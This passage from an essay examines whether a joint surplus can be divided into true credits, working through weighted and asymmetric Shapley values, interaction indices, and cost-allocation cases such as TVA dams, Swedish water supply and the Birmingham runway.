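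Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On weighted Shapley values*, characterized the whole family of weighted values by keeping efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom and replacing symmetry with two other conditions. The first is that if adding ingredients never lowers the value, no ingredient gets negative credit, which limits k to the range from 0 to 1. The second applies to partners, meaning ingredients that add nothing until all of them are present. If we work out the partners' combined credit and then divide it among them as a separate problem, each must get the same as before. The axioms don't choose the weights, so every k from 0 to 1 remains possible on the weekend. The extremes are included because Kalai and Samet allow some weights to be zero relative to others.

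*Shapley-like values without symmetry* (Clark and Montgomery-Smith, 2018) also drops symmetry, keeping efficiency and linearity (additivity plus the requirement that doubling every value doubles every credit) and replacing the other axioms with a condition called reasonableness. Another way to drop symmetry is to give unequal weights to the orders in which ingredients arrive. For two ingredients, this is equivalent to choosing k, which is the weight on the order in which the coast arrives last.

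One argument for equal weights is that swapping the labels "coast" and "friend" in the joint part of the value function would leave all the numbers the same. A rule based only on those numbers must therefore treat the two ingredients equally, since otherwise it would favour one because of its name.

This is a good argument about rules that use only the value function, but it doesn't show that the true division, if there is one, depends only on that function. Northcott's two bolts of lightning have the same effects on every set but carry different amounts of energy. He thinks the energies are irrelevant to which bolt produced the reaction, and he may be right, but that is a claim about lightning and has to be defended separately. And if the sceptic is right that neither bolt produced any particular part of the reaction, symmetry can't make it true that each produced an equal part.

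Bargaining gives another argument for equal weights. Serrano describes Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, in which players take turns proposing a division. In its simplest version, we choose a proposer at random, and if anyone refuses the proposal, the proposer drops out with nothing. Suppose someone owns the coast and can charge for it. When the owner proposes, the friend will accept 1, the amount the friend could get without the coast, so the owner keeps 8. When the friend proposes, the owner will accept 2. If each is equally likely to propose, the owner can expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5 and the friend 4.

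Here the Shapley value is a prediction, and equal treatment rests on the fact that each side is equally likely to make the offer. If the owner proposed 70 per cent of the time, the expected result would be 6.2 and 2.8. But the actual coast makes no offers and can't threaten to leave, so the weekend contains no such fact to determine the weights.

### Whether the credits must add up

Kaiserman's objection to the "pie fallacy" challenges efficiency, an axiom that can seem too obvious to need defending. He argues that if A shoots a victim dead, A is no less responsible when B shoots at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed. But if the victim is so hardy that it takes both bullets, he thinks A is less responsible, because A's shot was only part of what was needed.

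If we count a death as 1, the Shapley value gives A a credit of 1 for shooting alone and 1/2 for acting with B, whether each did enough to kill or only part of what was needed. Because there is only one death to divide, it can't distinguish these last two cases, which is a serious fault in a measure of responsibility.

The fault matters less for the weekend, because its surplus needs both ingredients, just as the hardy victim's death needed both shots. Kaiserman agrees that each cause is then only partly responsible. But he thinks A's responsibility is reduced because A's shot was not enough to kill, not because B is also responsible. It would be reduced in the same way if the second gun had gone off by accident and nobody else was to blame.

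Some purposes do need a fixed total, because there is a definite sum of money to hand over. Three partners can't each take home half of the profits. Many assume that a victim's compensation should add up to the loss, so that what one wrongdoer pays depends on what the others pay, though Kaiserman disputes this. Accountants who charge a shared cost to several departments have to recover the whole cost and no more, which is one reason some have turned to Shapley's axioms. Nobody has to hand out the weekend's 9 units of enjoyment, so someone who asks how much depended on each ingredient can report 8 and 7, even though these add up to more than 9. Anyone who wants to divide the 9 units into shares must already have decided to treat enjoyment like a sum of money.

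### Splitting the friend in two

Like Braham and van Hees's method, the Shapley value depends on how we list the ingredients. The friend could come only because two conditions held: the friend was free that weekend and was willing to come. Suppose we list these as separate ingredients. Neither is worth anything without the other, and neither adds anything to the coast without the other. The parts of the value function are now

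- 2 for the coast,
- 1 for "free" and "willing" together,
- 6 for all three together.

The coast gets 2 + 6/3 = 4. "Free" and "willing" each get 1/2 + 6/3 = 2.5, or 5 between them. The coast's share has dropped from 5 to 4 and the friend's has risen from 4 to 5, so the friend now counts for more than the coast, even though only the list of ingredients has changed.

We can push this as far as we like. If we describe the coast as m conditions and the friend as n conditions, and the surplus needs all of them, the coast's conditions get a total of

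2 + 6m/(m + n).

The coast gets 2.6 if we list nine conditions for the friend and one for the coast, and 7.4 if we list nine for the coast and one for the friend. Every fraction strictly between 0 and 1 is the right value of k under some list. All of these divisions satisfy all of Shapley's axioms, because the axioms require us to treat ingredients alike but don't specify what counts as one ingredient.

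Not all splitting has this effect. If we divide the friend's visit into Saturday and Sunday, and each day brings half of the friend's value and half of the surplus whether or not the friend stays for the other day, the coast still gets 5. Shapley also found economic cases in which splitting hardly matters, such as one where many small landowners pool their fields and labour. If each owner is already small compared with the whole, splitting them into still smaller owners leaves the values almost unchanged. That reasoning doesn't apply to the weekend, which has only two ingredients, both of them large.

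When the players are people, changing the list of players often changes the facts. Serrano gives the example of a parliament with 100 seats, in which one party has 35 and five others have 13 each. It takes 51 votes to pass a law. The Shapley value gives the large party 1/3 of the power and each small party 2/15. If the five small parties merged, they would have 65 seats and all the power. This is the right result because the merger changes who can act separately: a merged party votes as a block, and separate parties might not.

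If three people must all agree before they can share 6, they get 2 each. If two of them unite and bargain as one, the pair gets 3 instead of 4. Game theorists call this the joint-bargaining paradox. The three people can be counted separately because each has a vote, but "free" and "willing" have no votes, so no such fact settles whether to count them as one ingredient or two.

Weights could restore the earlier division, but to choose them we must already know that the friend was one ingredient and the coast was another. If "free" and "willing" have weight 1/2 each and the coast has weight 1, the coast again gets half of the surplus and is back at 5. But someone who started with the longer list would see no reason to give its members unequal weights.

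A more principled repair is to merge partners, in Kalai and Samet's sense, before dividing. "Free" and "willing" are partners because neither adds anything without the other. The coast is not a partner of either because it is worth 2 alone. Merging "free" and "willing" restores 5 and 4 without relying on which list came first. But this repair works only if the parts are worth exactly nothing alone. If a friend who is free but unwilling to travel would at least telephone, and the call is worth 0.01, "free" and "willing" are no longer partners, and the coast's credit drops from 5 to 4. And if the coast and the friend were each worthless alone, so that any value required all three ingredients, any two of the three would be partners, and the rule wouldn't determine which two to merge.

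Giving up efficiency doesn't solve the problem either. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) discusses the Banzhaf value, which averages what an ingredient adds to each set of the others, counting every set equally. With two ingredients, it gives 5 and 4, like the Shapley value. After the split, "free" and "willing" get 2 each, so the friend's total stays at 4, an attractive property that the Shapley value lacks. But the coast's credit still depends on how we describe the friend. It falls from 5 to 3.5 because only one of the four sets the coast could join contains both of the conditions it needs.

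### Reporting 2, 1 and 6

The axioms have trouble only with the 6, so we could leave it undivided. Researchers in machine learning have developed interaction indices, which give credit to groups of ingredients as well as to single ones. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) applies one, for instance, to a model that judges whether a text is positive. The word "not" reverses the effect of "good", and a list of separate credits for the two words hides this.

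Their index has an adjustable limit on the size of groups that can receive credit. If the limit is 1, only single ingredients can, and the index is the Shapley value. If the limit is 2, each single ingredient gets its stand-alone value, and each pair gets its surplus, averaged over the sets of other ingredients that come before both members of the pair in a random order. The weekend has no other ingredients to average over, so the coast gets 2, the friend gets 1 and the pair gets 6.

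An older method, the Shapley interaction index, also gives the pair 6, but it gives the coast 5 and the friend 4. The total is 15 because the index counts the surplus twice, once in the pair's credit and again in the individual credits. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that such credits don't add up to the value we set out to explain.

The standard axioms don't single out the division 2, 1 and 6. Tsai and colleagues explain that linearity, symmetry, efficiency and the null-player axiom no longer determine a single answer once pairs can receive credit. In the weekend example, we could move 1 unit of the surplus from the pair to the coast and 1 to the friend, which gives the coast 3, the friend 2 and the pair 4. This division satisfies all four axioms. So does any other division that moves equal amounts from the pair to each member, including the one that moves the whole surplus and gives 5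 and 4 again.

Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore add an axiom about value that appears only when a whole group is present. Smaller groups within that group get none of this value if they are below the maximum size. The axiom makes their index unique, but in the weekend example it assigns the 6 to the pair and not to the coast or the friend, which is the sceptic's own position. Someone who thinks the coast made 3 of the 6 would reject the axiom, so the index's uniqueness gives them no reason to change their view.

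Other indices are also unique, each under its own axioms, and *SHAP-IQ* (2023) lists several. Tsai and colleagues require that the credits, added up over the members and subgroups of any set, come as close as possible to that set's actual value, with some sets counting more than others. This avoids an axiom about who owns the joint value. For the weekend it gives 2, 1 and 6 again, because these three numbers reproduce all four values exactly. That exact fit is a better reason to report them than an axiom that simply assigns the 6 to the pair.

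The two methods come apart when a surplus needs more ingredients than the largest group that can receive credit. Take the split friend again and allow credit only for single ingredients and pairs:

| | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | 2 | 1 |
| Free | 0 | −1 |
| Willing | 0 | −1 |
| Coast and free | 2 | 3 |
| Coast and willing | 2 | 3 |
| Free and willing | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 9 |

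The 6 now depends on three ingredients together but has to be credited to smaller groups, so we again have to decide how to divide it. The Shapley-Taylor index splits it equally among the three pairs, but this equal split is a choice too. As *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out, the credits would still add up to the total if we gave the orders unequal weights.

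If we allow credit for all three together, the two methods no longer disagree. Both give 2 to the coast, 1 to "free" and "willing" together, and 6 to all three. These are the same numbers as before we split the friend into "free" and "willing". Leaving the surplus undivided therefore avoids the most serious problem for the Shapley value.

It still requires some choices. If we started from the full weekend, we would report losses of 8 and 7 with a correction of −6, and a change of scale could still remove the surplus.

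For many practical questions, reporting the surplus separately is more useful than dividing it. If we know that the coast is worth 2 alone, the friend is worth 1 alone and the surplus is 6, we can work out that the weekend will be worth 2 if the friend cancels. We can't work this out from the credits of 5 and 4, because they would be the same if the coast were worth 5 alone, the friend were worth 4 alone and there were no surplus. In that case, a cancellation would reduce the weekend's value by 4 instead of 7.

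Of the 9, 2 would have come from the coast alone, 1 would have come without it, and 6 needed both. This breakdown doesn't show how much of the 6 was due to the coast, and a sceptic will say that there is no such number to find. Someone who has to pay the owner of the coast still needs a figure between 2 and 8, and will have to get it from an agreement or from the purpose of the payment.

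## Cost allocation as a test

When several users share a dam, a runway or a computer department, someone has to bill each of them, and the bills usually have to add up to the whole cost. We could leave the weekend's 6 undivided, but a public agency can't leave its debts undivided. Accountants, engineers and economists have worked on this problem since the 1930s, often with large sums at stake. If there is a privileged way to divide a joint product, their work is a good place to look for it.

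### How a shared cost becomes a value function

*Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) begins with three imaginary towns that need more water. Town A could build its own supply for $6.5 million, B for $4.2 million and C for $1.5 million, a total of $12.2 million. One system for all three would cost $10.6 million. B lies between the other two, so A and C save nothing by cooperating without it.

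To turn these costs into a value function, we ask how much each group saves by building together:

v(S) = (total cost if the members of S build separately) − (cost of serving S together).

Together, A and B save $0.4 million, B and C save $0.4 million, A and C save nothing, and all three save $1.6 million. Merging two groups never raises the total cost, because the merged group can still build separate systems if that is cheaper, so v is superadditive. A town on its own saves nothing, so every stand-alone value is zero and the whole $1.6 million is surplus.

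Most researchers in this field want a division in the core, which here means that no town or pair of towns pays more than it would by itself. Ransmeier's 1942 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority proposed this test before game theorists had a name for it. Many divisions pass, so researchers have looked for ways to pick one. To find the nucleolus, we measure how much more each town or pair saves under a proposed division than it could save alone, and make the smallest of these advantages as large as possible. The weak nucleolus does the same with the advantage per member, and the proportional nucleolus with the advantage relative to what the group could save by itself. The credits for the saving of 1.6 are then:

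| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Shapley value | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Weak nucleolus | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Proportional nucleolus | 0 | 1.60 | 0 |

All four divisions are in the core, yet B's share ranges from a third of the saving to all of it. Young and colleagues explain the last row by B's veto power, since A and C can't save anything without B. But B also needs A or C to save anything.

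### Thomas's sceptical argument and Callen's reply

The accountant Arthur Thomas argued in two studies for the American Accounting Association (1969 and 1974) that the allocations in financial accounts are arbitrary and "incorrigible", meaning that no fact about the world could confirm or refute them. In *Financial Cost Allocations*, Callen (1977) set out this argument and tried to answer it with the Shapley value.

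Thomas's main example was depreciation, the practice of spreading an asset's cost over the years a firm uses it. The most defensible method makes depreciation follow the revenue the asset brings in. Callen illustrates it with a project that costs $1,000 and brings in $278, $450 and $500 over three years, a return of 10 per cent a year. The first year's return on $1,000 is $100, so the other $178 of that year's cash counts as depreciation. Thomas accepted that this method might be justified for an asset that works independently. But assets usually interact, and then nobody can identify the revenue each one brings in, so Thomas concluded that all allocations among interacting assets are equally justifiable.

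Callen adds a smaller project, B, and supposes that the two projects help each other:

| | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | $1,000 | $500 | $1,484 |
| Year 1 cash | $278 | $94 | $450 |
| Year 2 cash | $450 | $250 | $750 |
| Year 3 cash | $500 | $250 | $800 |
| Annual return | 10% | 8% | 15% |

In the first year the surplus is 450 − 278 − 94 = 78. The Shapley value gives half of it to each project, so A gets 278 + 39 = 317 and B gets 94 + 39 = 133.

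Callen saw that another method would not answer Thomas, because accountants already had too many. He therefore argued that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies three reasonable axioms. He took the axioms from Mossin's work on company mergers, and they are similar to Shapley's own. Under one axiom, if a project doesn't interact with the rest of the firm, its depreciation schedule should depend only on its own costs and revenues.

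He writes that allocations need not be arbitrary or incorrigible as long as accountants are willing to accept these axioms and the Shapley value that follows from them. He adds that without a uniquely justifiable method, "Thomas is probably correct."

This reply changes what "corrigible" means. Thomas asked whether any fact could show that an allocation was wrong, while Callen asked whether only one method meets certain standards. A method could pass Callen's test and still fail Thomas's. Suppose one accountant credits A with 317 of the first year's 450, another with 278 and a third with 356. As with the weekend, removing either project would not show which accountant is right, because all three expect the same results.

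The choice of rule can still matter a great deal. After Callen divides all the costs and cash flows by the Shapley value, A appears to earn 14.3 per cent a year and B 16.3 per cent, although A was the better project when each stood alone. If we instead divide each combined figure in proportion to the stand-alone figures, A earns about 16 per cent and B about 13. A director who wanted to reward the manager of the more profitable project would choose B's manager under the first rule and A's under the second, and no further information about the projects would show which choice was right.

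The axioms also leave open what the accountant should divide. Callen says that dividing the cash flows and then calculating depreciation is equivalent to dividing the depreciation directly. The results are within about a dollar of each other in his example, but the two methods aren't equivalent in general, because the calculation involves a rate of return, and rates of return don't add. Suppose machine A costs 100 and brings in 100 in the first year and 11 in the second, machine B costs 100 and brings in 10 and then 110, and the pair costs 200 and brings in 200 and then 150. Using the Shapley value to divide the first year's depreciation directly gives A 95, while using it to divide the cash flows first gives A about 84.

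Thomas overstated one point, because not all allocations are equally justifiable. An accountant who credited A with only 100 of the 450 would have to explain why it deserved less than the 278 it could bring in alone. But ruling out extreme allocations still leaves a wide range, in this case from 278 to 356 for A. Callen cites Eckel's 1976 article *Arbitrary and Incorrigible Allocations* as a sign that not all accountants had accepted Thomas's conclusions.

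### What companies do

Companies went on allocating costs while this dispute continued. Biddle and Steinberg describe two surveys in their chapter of Young's collection *Cost Allocation* (1985). In the one Mautz and Skousen published in 1968, 306 of 346 firms said they divided common costs such as advertising, research and administration among their divisions. In the firms that also supplied financial data, these costs averaged 7.83 per cent of sales, while earnings averaged 6.29 per cent. The method of allocation could therefore decide whether a division seemed to make a profit. Mautz and Skousen also looked closely at six firms and found that changing the method could change the ranking of the divisions.

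Fremgen and Liao surveyed large diversified firms in 1981, and most said that one reason they allocated common costs was to remind managers that these costs exist and that the divisions' earnings have to cover them. Any allocation that managers notice can serve this purpose, whether or not it is correct.

Accountants have also proposed better formulas, and Biddle and Steinberg compare three of them on one example. Three divisions can share a service that costs $500, but to use it they would also have to spend $50, $100 and $750 respectively. Buying the service independently would cost them $400, $700 and $1,000.

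| Proposal | Division 1 | Division 2 | Division 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moriarity | $230 | $320 | −$50 |
| Louderback | $146 | $250 | $104 |
| Balachandran and Ramakrishnan | $159 | $227 | $114 |

Moriarity divides the total saving in proportion to each division's cheapest alternative. Division 3 has the most expensive alternative, so it gets so much of the saving that the others end up paying division 3 to use the service. Louderback avoids this by dividing the $500 in proportion to the difference between a division's independent cost and its own extra spending. Balachandran and Ramakrishnan use the cheapest alternative instead of the independent cost, which matters only for division 2, because it could buy the shared service by itself and spend $600 in all. Louderback had a good objection to Moriarity's formula, but no similar objection decides between the other two.

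Many economists would rather not allocate such costs at all. Biddle and Steinberg quote George Stigler's warning that an allocation is irrational if it changes how much of a product the firm makes, since the firm should compare the price with the extra cost of making more. In *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, Shubik (1984) attributes the disagreement to people's different jobs. An accountant wants the books to balance, a tax adviser wants a smaller tax bill, and a manager wants a control system that lets other people make decisions. In 1962 Shubik had proposed using Shapley's axioms for internal accounting, but he denies that any accounting scheme can serve all these purposes.

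### Three purposes for one system of dams

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a US government agency that builds and runs dams on the Tennessee River. *Tennessee Valley Authority Program* explains that the TVA Act of 1933 made the agency responsible for dividing the cost of dams that served several purposes, including navigation, flood control and electric power. The division was politically sensitive because people used the TVA's electricity rates as a yardstick for those of private companies. Time's *Power* reports that the agency's ousted chairman, Arthur Morgan, accused a fellow director, David Lilienthal, of wanting to charge most of the expenses to navigation and flood control, which would have made public power look cheap.

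Young reproduces cost estimates from Ransmeier's study. Rounded to millions of dollars, they are:

| Purposes served | Cost |
|---|---|
| Navigation only | 163.5 |
| Flood control only | 140.8 |
| Power only | 250.1 |
| Navigation and flood control | 301.6 |
| Navigation and power | 378.8 |
| Flood control and power | 367.4 |
| All three | 412.6 |

Three separate systems would cost 554.4, so combining them saves 141.9. Engineers usually divide such costs by the method of separable costs and remaining benefits (SCRB), which grew out of the TVA's procedures. A purpose's separable cost is the extra cost of including it when the system already serves the others. For power, this is 412.6 − 301.6 = 111.0. The separable costs of navigation and flood control are 45.2 and 33.8. The three total 190.0, which leaves 222.6 of the combined system's cost to divide.

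The next step is to find the most that each purpose could justify paying, which is the smaller of its benefit and the cost of serving it alone. Subtracting its separable cost gives its remaining benefit. If each purpose is worth at least what it would cost alone, the remaining benefits are 118.3 for navigation, 107.1 for flood control and 139.1 for power. The method divides the 222.6 in these proportions. Power therefore pays

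111.0 + 222.6 × 139.1/364.5 ≈ 196.0.

A simpler method that the TVA considered, which Tijs and Driessen call the equal charge method, divides the 222.6 into three equal parts. Applying these and two other methods to Ransmeier's figures gives the following charges:

| Method | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal charge | 119.4 | 108.0 | 185.2 |
| SCRB | 117.5 | 99.2 | 196.0 |
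| Shapley value | 117.8 | 100.8 | 194.0 |
| Nucleolus | 116.2 | 93.5 | 202.8 |
| Lowest charge in the core | 45.2 | 33.8 | 111.0 |
| Highest charge in the core | 163.5 | 140.8 | 250.1 |

The four methods give fairly similar results, assigning power between 45 and 49 per cent of the total cost. This might suggest that they are all close to the right answer. Parker (1943), in *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects*, similarly concluded that the TVA's final allocations were approximately correct, because even a large change in how the common costs are divided has a much smaller effect on each purpose's share of the total.

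This is good evidence that using a different standard method would not have changed power's charge very much, but not that the charge was close to a true value. The four methods agree because they all treat the purposes fairly evenly, as a sceptic would expect of methods designed to be fair. Power could have paid as little as 27 per cent or as much as 61 per cent without any purpose, or pair of purposes, paying more than it would have cost to serve separately. Neither Morgan nor Lilienthal could have found a fact about the dams that singled out one share within this range.

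The TVA said it relied on judgement and not on any one formula. Ransmeier had little respect for pure judgement as a method, and according to Young, he thought the agency had really used a forerunner of SCRB and then rounded the results.

### Seven ways to pay for Swedish water

Young and colleagues also tested seven methods on a real case, 18 municipalities in Skåne, in southern Sweden. The municipalities could have formed 262,143 combinations, so the researchers merged them into six groups, labelled A, H, K, L, M and T. They warn that treating all 18 separately might have given different results. They estimated the cost of supplying each combination of groups with the extra water that planners in 1970 expected them to need by 1980. Supplying the six groups separately would have cost 108.61 million Swedish kronor, compared with 83.82 million for a joint system.

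| Method | A | H | K | L | M | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 10.13 | 21.00 | 3.19 | 8.22 | 34.22 | 7.07 |
| By demand | 13.07 | 16.01 | 7.30 | 6.87 | 28.48 | 12.08 |
| SCRB | 19.54 | 13.28 | 5.62 | 10.90 | 16.66 | 17.82 |
| Shapley value | 20.01 | 10.71 | 6.61 | 10.37 | 16.94 | 19.18 |
| Nucleolus | 20.35 | 12.06 | 5.00 | 8.61 | 18.32 | 19.49 |
| Weak nucleolus | 20.03 | 12.52 | 3.94 | 9.07 | 18.54 | 19.71 |
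| Proportional nucleolus | 20.36 | 12.46 | 3.52 | 8.67 | 18.82 | 19.99 |
| Cost of acting alone | 21.95 | 17.08 | 10.91 | 15.88 | 20.81 | 21.98 |

The two simplest methods fail the basic test that no group should pay more than it would cost to supply itself. Group M, which includes the city of Malmö, could supply itself for 20.81 million, but it would pay 34.22 million if the municipalities divided the cost by population and 28.48 million if they divided it by demand. Dividing by population also overcharges H. Neither method accounts for H and M already having good access to the region's two main lakes, while A and T are remote and expensive to reach.

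SCRB and the Shapley value don't overcharge any single group, but they do overcharge some combinations of groups. H, K and L could build their own system for 27.26 million, but together they would pay 29.80 million under SCRB and 27.69 million under the Shapley value. This can happen under SCRB because it uses the extra cost of including each group but not of including several at once. The Shapley value uses the costs of all combinations, but it still falls outside the core here, as it did for the three gloves.

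The nucleolus and its two variants avoid this fault, since they always give a division in the core when there is one. To choose among them, Young and colleagues imagined that the project went 4 million kronor over budget. They thought it obvious that nobody's bill should then fall, a requirement they call monotonicity. But K's bill falls from 5.00 to 4.51 million under the nucleolus, and from 5.62 to 5.46 million under SCRB.

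The Shapley value and the weak nucleolus pass this test by charging every group an equal sixth of the overrun. Young and colleagues doubt that this is fair to participants who gain little from the project. The weak nucleolus can also give part of the savings to a participant who contributes nothing to them. The proportional nucleolus instead reduces everyone's savings by the same percentage. Young and colleagues found that it passed most of their tests, failing mainly on simplicity, and judged it the most promising of the seven methods for water projects.

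The municipalities divided the cost by population. Young and colleagues weren't surprised, because the better methods need reliable estimates of costs and demand many years ahead, while anyone can look up a population. They did this work at IIASA, a research institute whose guide for officials, *Sharing Costs Fairly* (1981), says that a correct answer to cost allocation "does not exist" and that officials should look for a nearly fair one.

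The institute also tried letting the participants set the charges. Decision makers from the six groups knew only their own demand, and in each round they bid for a place in the project. An organiser then chose the set of groups whose bids exceeded the cost of serving them by the largest amount. This gave excluded groups a reason to raise their bids and included groups a reason to lower them. By the tenth round, the bids were within a fraction of 1 per cent of a division in the core. Bidding is a sensible way to reach an agreement, but the core contains many divisions, and the one the groups reach depends on how they bid.

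### Why the principles can't all be satisfied

No method can pass every reasonable test when there are five or more participants, because Young proved that two of the most important tests conflict. One is that the method should always choose a division in the core if there is one. The other is a general form of monotonicity, which requires that if the cost of serving some groups rises and nothing else changes, nobody who belongs to all of those groups should pay less.

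The proof is short. Suppose that five users must share a cost of 11, and that some of them could serve themselves at these costs:

- users 3 and 5 for 3,
- users 1, 2 and 3 for 3,
- users 1, 3 and 4 for 9,
- users 2, 4 and 5 for 9,
- users 1, 2, 4 and 5 for 9.

Each user appears in exactly three of these groups, so under any division the groups' payments add up to three times 11, or 33. The groups' costs also add up to 33. In the core no group pays more than its cost, so each must pay exactly its cost, which happens only when the five users pay 0, 1, 2, 7 and 1. If the last group's cost and the cost of serving everyone both rise to 12, the same reasoning shows that the only division in the core is 3, 0, 0, 6 and 3. Users 2 and 4 now pay less, even though they belong to both of the groups whose costs rose.

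Young's recommendations changed as he considered other principles. In 1982 he and his colleagues doubted that the nucleolus was reasonable, because K could gain from an overrun. In the 1985 book he recommended it for single investments in which no group should subsidise another. By then he was giving weight to consistency, which requires that if we fix what some participants pay and apply the method again to the rest, the rest pay the same as before. The nucleolus satisfies this principle. He preferred the Shapley value for costs that people reassess regularly, because it rewards participants who become more efficient. He concluded that there is "no all-embracing solution to the cost allocation problem".

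### Sharing a runway

Airports seem to offer the best case for a privileged division. Large aircraft need a longer or stronger runway than small ones, so we can divide the runway into parts according to which aircraft need them. Tijs and Driessen describe a simple rule that two airport economists, Baker and Thompson, had proposed. The rule divides the cost of the part that all aircraft need equally among all landings. It divides the cost of the next part equally among all landings except those by the smallest type, and so on. In 1973 Littlechild and Owen showed that this rule gives the Shapley value.

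Young gives figures for Birmingham airport in 1968–69, when 11 types of aircraft made 13,572 landings. A runway for the smallest type, the Fokker Friendship, would have cost £65,899 a year. Dividing this equally among all landings gives a charge of £4.86 each. The Viscount needed a runway costing £76,725. Dividing the extra £10,826 among the 13,530 landings by types other than the Friendship adds £0.80 each, so the charge for a Viscount landing is £5.66. The Boeing 707 needed the full runway at £117,676, which was £2,236 more than any other type required. The 707 landed only 22 times, so the extra £2,236 adds £101.64 to the charge for each of its landings, bringing it to £162.24.

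This division seems less arbitrary than the others because it follows the physical facts. A Fokker doesn't need the last stretch, so it pays nothing for it. But these facts settle only who should help pay for each stretch and not how much each of them should pay. Here are four sets of fees, the last three worked out from the same data:

| Rule | Fokker | Viscount | Boeing 707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share each stretch equally among landings | £4.86 | £5.66 | £162.24 |
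| Share each stretch equally among types of aircraft | £142.64 | £0.74 | £777.54 |
| In proportion to the cost of the runway needed | £6.81 | £7.93 | £12.16 |
| Equal fee for every landing | £8.67 | £8.67 | £8.67 |

The third rule comes from the cost gap method, which Tijs and Driessen designed themselves. We can criticise both this rule and the equal fee on physical grounds. Without the 707s, the airport would have needed a runway costing only £115,440. Under either rule the other aircraft together pay more than £117,000, so they help pay for a stretch of runway they don't need.

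The second rule avoids this objection, since no aircraft pays for a stretch of runway it doesn't need. But it charges a Fokker about 190 times as much per landing as a Viscount, because the Fokkers' bill is split among only 42 landings and the Viscounts' among 9,555. Most people would reject these fees and divide the cost among landings instead of types. They would have good reasons, since each landing is a separate use of the runway and an airline can decide whether to make it. But these reasons are about how to run an airport and don't follow from the layout of the runway.

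It isn't always clear what should count as a participant. Young describes a mathematician who flies from Washington to give lectures in New York, Boston and Chicago. Separate trips would cost $120, $180 and $420, respectively, while one trip to all three cities costs $540. A trip to New York and Boston would cost $180, one to New York and Chicago $480, and one to Boston and Chicago $510. If the three sponsors are the participants, the Shapley value assigns $60 to New York, $105 to Boston and $375 to Chicago. Now suppose the mathematician gives two lectures in New York, three in Boston and one in Chicago. If each lecture is a participant, the sponsors' shares become $52, $123 and $365. Young says the right choice depends on the context.

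At Birmingham, only the last £2,236 of the runway's cost, less than 2 per cent, is for a stretch that just one type of aircraft needs. Two or more types need each of the remaining stretches, and dividing the cost of those raises the original problem. Suppose that two aircraft both need a stretch costing £10. Either alone would need all of it, so sharing it saves £10 that neither could save alone. The Shapley value splits the cost equally, but if one aircraft carries 100 passengers and the other 10, an airport could reasonably charge by the passenger instead, and both aircraft would still need the same stretch.

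## Causal order and asymmetric Shapley values

When two aircraft need the same stretch of runway, neither counts as joining the other. But ingredients sometimes have an order. Suppose the person had already booked the coast, and the friend decided to come after hearing about the trip. It seems natural to say that the friend joined a weekend worth 2 and raised its value to 9, and strange to say that the coast joined a visit that would never have happened without it. Yet the Shapley value gives both orders equal weight. Someone who thinks that credit follows causal order will want to divide the 9 using only the order in which the friend joins second.

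### Putting weights on the orders

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, turned this idea into a method for explaining the predictions of machine learning models. They drop symmetry and keep efficiency, the null-player axiom and linearity. An ingredient's credit is still an average of what it adds on joining, but some orders can count for more than others:

credit of i = sum over all orders π of w(π) × [v(i and everything before i in π) − v(everything before i in π)].

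Here w(π) is the weight of the order π. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. If they are all equal, the formula gives the ordinary Shapley value.

The weekend has only two orders. If w is the weight on the order in which the coast comes first, then

coast = 2w + 8(1 − w), friend = 7w + 1(1 − w).

The credits are 2 and 7 when w is 1, 5 and 4 when w is 1/2, and 8 and 1 when w is 0. They always add up to 9, because the value rises from 0 to 9 in two steps in either order.

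Game theorists studied these averages long before anyone used them to explain models. In *Probabilistic values for games*, Weber (1988) examined how each of Shapley's axioms narrows the ways to assign values, and called these averages random-order values. In *Variations on the shapley value*, Monderer and Samet (2002) surveyed the methods that result from changing the axioms. Haimanko (2000) studied a version in which each player arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If the coast is equally likely to arrive at any moment, and the chance that the friend has arrived by time t is t², the coast arrives first two-thirds of the time and gets a credit of 4.

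The three remaining axioms also allow values of k below 0 or above 1, which would put a negative weight on one of the orders. Kalai and Samet's condition on negative credit excludes those values but allows every k from 0 to 1, so causal knowledge has to determine k in place of symmetry.

Frye and colleagues describe two ways to use knowledge of causal order. Distal weighting gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their known effects, and no weight to the rest. It favours explanations in terms of root causes. Proximate weighting puts the effects before their causes, and favours explanations in terms of immediate causes.

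Either weighting can work with incomplete causal knowledge. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's outcome from genes, the state of the disease and a third factor such as age. If we know only that genes affect the disease, distal weighting gives 1/3 to each of the three orders, out of six, that put genes before disease. If we know nothing about the causes, all six orders count equally and the result is the Shapley value.

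### Three experiments

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight inputs, which include education and marital status. This leaves 967,680 of the 479,001,600 possible orders of the 12 inputs. Sex had a fairly small symmetric Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equal to about 3 per cent of the model's accuracy. That is a lot for one input, since the model was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for always guessing the lower income.

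Sex rose in the ranking because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. The symmetric value splits the credit for this shared information, while distal weighting gives it all to the input that comes first. The experiment shows that the order can matter a great deal, but not that sex caused the differences in the other inputs. The method counts any association between sex and those inputs, including one that arises from who happened to be in the sample.

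The second experiment used two invented sets of college admissions data. In the "fair" set, only test scores and the choice of department affected a person's chance of admission. Men still did better, with 62 per cent admitted against 38 per cent of women, because most of the women applied to the more competitive department. In the "unfair" set, referrals also raised the chance of admission, and more men than women received them. In that set, 64 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women were admitted. The models were not given the referral data.

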